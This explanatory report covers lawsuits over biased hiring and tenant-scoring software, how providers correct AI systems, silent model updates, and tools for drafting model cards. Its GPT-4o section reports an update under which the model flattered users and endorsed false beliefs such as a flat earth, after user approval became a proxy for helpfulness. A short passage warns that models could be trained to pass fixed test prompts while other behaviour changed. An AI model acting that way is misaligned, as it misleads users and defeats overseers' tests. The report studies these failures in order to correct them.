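The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on how to check hiring software for unequal effects. The agency later deleted that guidance, and on 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC planned to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of the month.

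Trump argued in the order that disparate impact theory pressures employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, even if they have treated every individual alike. An employer that hired by quota to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 would be doing something wrong. But disparate impact is also the main legal reason for an American company to compare how its software treats different groups. A law against intentional discrimination gives it no such reason, because hardly anyone deliberately builds a program that rejects older people.

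Private lawsuits over disparate impact can continue, because an executive order cannot repeal a law. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main statute on race and sex discrimination at work. But plaintiffs have lost the help of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose commissioners can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, a power that is most valuable when applicants cannot detect an error.

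The law on age is less secure. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act, and in January 2026 Workday urged Lin to agree. HR Dive (2026) reported that she refused on 6 March, partly because she found persuasive the EEOC's long-standing view that the act protects applicants. In July she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment, so an appeals court could still reject the age claim after years of litigation without considering whether the software is biased.

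### What the states have done

State law has become more important as federal enforcement has weakened. In March, Lin dismissed the applicants' claims under California law but allowed them to revise their complaint. The applicants added that Workday designs and controls its tools at its California headquarters, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that a company may face claims under California law for what it does in the state, even if the applicants live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, so this reasoning could extend the state's discrimination law to applicants across the country.

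California's rules on automated hiring, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for at least four years, so the evidence is more likely to still exist when somebody sues. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell people that they use it. Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Connecticut's rule does not help applicants find out about errors, however.

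New York City has gone furthest in requiring employers to publish results. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish impact ratios by sex, by race, and by combinations of the two. This is close to the reporting that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards. But the law does not require ratios for age or disability, so it would not have helped Mobley's age discrimination collective. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025, state auditors reported that city officials had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, where the auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

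### SafeRent: a settlement without a finding

Most American lawsuits that survive the early stages end in a settlement. The best-known settlement involving an algorithm concerns SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid most of her rent. The landlord's agent turned her down because her SafeRent score was too low. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but she was still refused.

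Louis and others sued in 2022. They argued that the score gave weight to credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. If they were right, the score left out the fact that mattered most to whether the landlord would be paid, which is a different kind of fault from a small test set or a proxy label. In 2023 a judge allowed important parts of the case to continue.

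SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for those applicants. The settlement gave voucher holders across the country substantial protection much sooner than a trial and appeals would have. But no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The settlement also did not require SafeRent to publish how often the score had been wrong about tenants of different races, so other companies that leave vouchers out of their scores can't learn from the case how large the effect is.

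Evidence can also stay hidden from the public in cases that go further. Judges commonly issue protective orders, which let each side see the other's confidential records but forbid sharing them. The lawyers and their experts may then know a program's pass rates for each group while employers who are still buying it do not. Parties can ask a judge to seal sensitive parts of their court filings, and settlements often require each side to return or destroy the other's documents.

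Delay is another weakness of these lawsuits. By the hearing in March 2027, *Mobley* will be more than four years old, and the court will not yet have considered whether the tools are biased. Some of that time went to legal arguments that would arise in any new kind of case. Some of the delay may have been avoidable. In January 2026 a judge said there was evidence that the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed this and said they were in talks with other firms about joining the case. Meanwhile, the product has changed, for example with the addition of HiredScore, so any finding could concern versions that employers no longer use.

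### Eightfold: asking for the file

The plaintiffs in a newer case don't need group statistics. In January 2026 two jobseekers sued Eightfold, another provider of hiring software, in a California court. They allege that the company gathered information about applicants from outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses only data that applicants or its customers provide.

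The jobseekers rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, and a similar California law. Before rejecting someone because of a background-checking company's report, an employer must give that person a copy, and the person can then dispute any mistakes. If Eightfold's rankings count as such reports, rejected applicants would gain a right to see them, rather like the European rights to an explanation.

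Applicants could then catch errors that no statistical test would reveal, such as a job the software had left out or a qualification that belonged to someone else. As in Europe, one person's file would not reveal a pattern. But applicants would know that a program had ranked them and which company had supplied it. Mobley had to infer both from a web address and an email that arrived in the middle of the night.

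## Whether systems and their documentation are corrected afterwards

Lawsuits over biased software can last for years, but a provider that accepts that its system is faulty can sometimes repair it within days. How quickly it acts depends partly on how visible the error is and whether a better version is ready. Even after a repair, deployers may not learn what was wrong, because the provider has to correct its documentation separately.

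### OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The error affected ChatGPT's users generally rather than one group, and its correction was one of the fastest on record.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
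| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives in every conversation) late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its detailed account |

During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Approval had become a proxy label for helpfulness, much as cost was for medical need in the care-management algorithm.

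OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-release test for it. It released the update because the users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

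Once everyone had the new version, users quickly found problems the trial had missed. Dai and colleagues describe posts showing ChatGPT endorsing flat-earth beliefs, and complaints from users that it had become worse at quantitative tasks. Some users gave it absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go.

The episode also made OpenAI pay more attention to people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said had been less common a year earlier. Posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT had already increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Dai and colleagues report that someone monitoring the forum could have noticed the increase almost immediately. The posts could not show how common such use was among all ChatGPT users.

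OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company then published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) recalled calling the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a technical outage.

In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted its release notes had included too little information. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. The account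 does not show how well OpenAI has kept these promises.

OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. If a speech recogniser has misheard an accent since its first release, the provider has no better version to restore. When people have downloaded the model, as with Whisper, the provider also can't replace their copies.

### Face analysis software after *Gender Shades*

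Correcting a differential error usually means building a new version, and outsiders then have to test whether it is better. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of the face analysis programs from the *Gender Shades* study. The companies had received the *Gender Shades* results on 19 December 2017, in a draft that did not name their competitors. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs of members of parliament through the new versions, and also through programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered.

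| Company | In the original study | Error rate, darker women, May 2017 | Error rate, darker women, August 2018 | Error rate, everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The number of darker-skinned women misclassified by Microsoft's program fell from about 56 to about four, out of roughly 270. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies had not improved results for one group by making the programs less accurate for everyone else.

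The comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their systems may also have improved since then. The other three companies might have released better versions anyway. But at all three, accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the original study highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because none of them wanted to look worst.

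The new versions may also have worked better on these photographs than on others. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but had published enough information for anyone to rebuild the collection. Testing the programs on a different set of faces would have given stronger evidence.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured in their follow-up audit. IBM had counted only results in which its program was more than 99% confident, so a customer who used all of the program's answers would have had a much higher error rate than IBM reported.

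The repair also applied to only one task, guessing gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, the rate of false matches for Asian and African American faces was often 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces. In June 2020, amid protests over racial injustice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing its use.

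Correcting an error can create other problems. To make its training data more diverse, IBM gathered photographs from Flickr for face recognition research without asking the people in them. Few of those people could have expected their faces to be used this way.

Few audits have had such clear effects. Audits of AI systems seldom lead to a redesign, a recall or a new rule. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has changed anything, as with the care-management algorithm.

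### Updates that outsiders cannot see

To repeat an audit, researchers need to know whether the system has changed since the first audit. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how much providers of large models disclose about such changes. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior but that the provider has not made public. It can occur at three layers.

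| Layer | What may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model itself, through further training or compression | GPT-4o's training update in April 2025 |
| System | The system prompt, safety filters, search tools, or the rules that send each request to a particular model | The new system prompt that OpenAI added on 27 April |
| Surface | The version behind the chatbot or behind the service for software developers | A chatbot and another company's app that answer differently under the same model name |

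During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model, then its instructions, and then the model again within about five days. Anyone who tested ChatGPT on the Friday and again on the Tuesday would have tested two different systems, both called GPT-4o.

Abraham and Bucknall asked up to 29 questions about each of nine providers, including whether it kept a public list of changes and how long it supported old versions. The average score was 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points (23 of 37) and Meta had the fewest (eight).

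| What the provider does | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety between successive versions | 6 |
| Documents how customers can stay on a fixed version | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
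| Identifies the exact version it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the version in use is the one it tested | 0 |

Most of these companies therefore test their models and publish results, but customers can't confirm that the results apply to the system they are using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers can choose dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not state which one produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months.

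Anthropic came closest, because its recent system cards identify a fixed version. But some of its results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, and outsiders cannot check whether the company serves the version it tested.

Better identification of model versions is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. The code changes if the contents change, so a researcher who records it during an audit can return to exactly the same version later.

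Six of the nine providers also have terms of service that may deter independent testing. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking, although it scored highest as a percentage of the points available to it. The other five place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, in language broad enough to worry some testers. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and benchmarking was one of the concerns, according to press reports. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university researcher.

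The scores measure what companies disclose, not how often they change their systems in secret. One author did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, none of the questions is about results by group.

An undisclosed change to a system can make an error report impossible to verify. Suppose a user saves an example of a chatbot giving worse advice in one dialect, and two months later the company can't reproduce the problem. Without a record of changes, the user can't tell whether the company fixed the error or an unrelated change hid this one example of it.

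A new version also doesn't reach everyone at once. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Customers who stayed with it would still have had any errors that a later model had corrected.

### When a change should lead to new tests

Existing rules often require companies to report or reassess "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers.

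| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Measurably different behaviour on a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search tools or similar parts | Record and disclose the change within a set time |

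Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to disclose the system prompt it introduced on 27 April 2025. The original update would probably have set off the drift trigger, because the model's tone had changed in many kinds of conversation. It might not have set off the capability trigger, because the company's usual test results looked normal. In that case, OpenAI could have met its obligations by updating a document, without running the new tests that might have revealed the problem.

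The two researchers offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They also warn that providers could train their models to behave consistently on the fixed prompts while other behaviour changed, and suggest varying the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. They want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, because terms of service can restrict such testing.

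The triggers would also need separate thresholds for each group to detect differential errors. Suppose an update raises a speech recogniser's error rate from 10% to 30% for speakers who make up 1% of the test recordings, and leaves everyone else's rate unchanged:

change in overall error rate = 1% × (30% − 10%) = 0.2 percentage points

A trigger set at one percentage point would miss this change. About 60 speakers from the affected group in each of two separate tests would be enough to detect it, according to the sample-size formula used for tests before release. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 in each. Running both versions on the same recordings usually reduces the number needed, because differences between speakers then affect the comparison less.

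### Drafting risk sections from cards and incidents

A provider that wants to update a card also has to know which risks to add. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, present a tool that drafts the risk section from what others have already reported. It draws on the 2,672 distinct risk sections from Hugging Face and 649 cases from the AI Incident Database, and works in four steps:

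1. It compares the model's description with other cards and incidents, and retrieves the most similar ones.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the risks it finds in a standard form and drops or adapts those that do not fit the model.
3. The tool links each risk to a likely use of the model, such as matching applicants to jobs, and adds suggestions for reducing it.
4. It ranks the risks by how many of these uses they affect, and gives priority to those that have already caused harm.

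The tool could alert developers to errors found in other companies' products. If the developer of a new image classifier had never heard that an earlier one labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", the tool could retrieve that incident and suggest a warning.

Rao and colleagues first checked whether the tool could reproduce the risks in popular, well-written cards from the models' descriptions alone. Using the ten most similar cards, the version they chose found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it proposed matched one on the original card. The other 80% may still be valid, because even good cards are incomplete, and many of those the researchers examined were relevant. But a developer would have to review a long list to separate useful warnings from repetition.

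In the first user study, 50 AI developers considered using a language model in hiring and wrote an email asking their manager to approve it. Each of them saw one model's original risk section and a RiskRAG report on another. They rated the reports on a five-point scale:

| Statement | Original card | RiskRAG | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a wide range of risks | 3.40 | 4.46 | Yes |
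| Offers clear ways to reduce risks | 3.08 | 4.08 | Yes |
| Explains risks in a way that is easy to understand | 3.75 | 4.17 | No |
| Is relevant to the task | 4.04 | 4.27 | No |

Overall, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. All the participants were men living in the United States, so the study shows little about what other people would find useful.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for a media company, for example two speech recognisers for television subtitles, then read about a past incident and the models' risks before making a final choice. Developers and designers gave better reasons for their choices after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading the original cards. The improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Preference for RiskRAG ranged from 58% of developers to 70% of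 media professionals, but with only 38 developers, the 58% could easily be due to chance.

Participants often became less confident in their choice after reading about risks, but their confidence did not fall significantly more with RiskRAG. The study could not show whether they chose better models, because the researchers had deliberately paired models with similar strengths and risks.

As with a copied warning, someone still has to test whether a risk that RiskRAG drafts applies to the new model. The tool also can't retrieve an error that no developer or journalist has described.

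*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes MCGenie, a tool that drafts a whole model card from the developer's own files and research papers. Of the 48 cards it generated, 26 were entirely correct, and most of the errors in the others were minor. It was less consistent with caveats and recommendations, which require judgement. Such a tool could fill many blank cards with little effort, but it can't document an error that users discovered after release unless someone has recorded it in the files.

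*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) presents a method for revising the templates that developers fill in, but leaves the harder problem of automatically updating existing model cards to future work. For now, someone at the company usually has to notice that a card is out of date and decide to change it.

### Why a provider might leave a card unchanged

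A revised model card mostly benefits people other than the provider that wrote it. A deployer can use it to change a threshold, add a human check or switch to another product. The provider has to pay for the tests, and may lose customers or face lawsuits over the results. Abraham and Bucknall expect their triggers to meet resistance from providers for similar reasons, including the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and less freedom to change their products.

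Suppose a provider learns in March that its hiring program wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants over 50, but only 10% of younger ones. If the provider publishes these figures, anyone the program rejects in April can use them as evidence that the provider knew about the disparity. If it says nothing and replaces the model in May, rejected applicants may never find out what the old version did. If they do sue, the provider may already have deleted that version, unless the prospect of a lawsuit had obliged it to preserve the evidence.

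US law gives companies some protection when they correct an error. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a repair or warning made after the harm to prove that a product was defective or that a company was negligent. But the claimant may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company disputes that. A new warning on a model card would probably fall under the rule, but test results published alongside it might not. If a provider discloses an error but keeps selling the same version, the rule does not stop people harmed later from using the disclosure as evidence, because it came before their harm.

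European rules could discourage corrections too. A high-risk system already on the market is exempt from many of the AI Act's duties until its design changes significantly. A provider that redesigns a hiring program to reduce bias could therefore lose the exemption, while a competitor that leaves its biased program alone would keep it. Legislators could avoid this by letting providers keep the exemption when the main purpose of a change is to correct a documented error.

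Providers also take risks by staying silent. Deployers that relied on figures the provider knew to be wrong may have a claim against it, and a court may order the company to hand over its internal tests. Customers may also trust a provider more if it admits mistakes. Still, providers have the strongest reasons to withhold a warning before they repair a fault, which is when deployers most need it. Companies find it much easier to publish a fault that they have already repaired. IBM and Microsoft announced better results for darker-skinned women alongside their new versions, and OpenAI published its detailed account after it had restored the old model.

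Raji and Buolamwini describe a compromise modelled on how researchers report security flaws. The *Gender Shades* researchers gave the companies their results privately, then published them 52 days later with the companies' names, whether or not each company had released a fix. A regulator could set a similar deadline for errors that providers find themselves. The case for waiting is weaker than it is for security flaws, though. Publishing a security flaw early can help criminals break into computers, but publishing that a program makes errors with a particular accent does not, and users with that accent keep encountering those errors while the company prepares its announcement.
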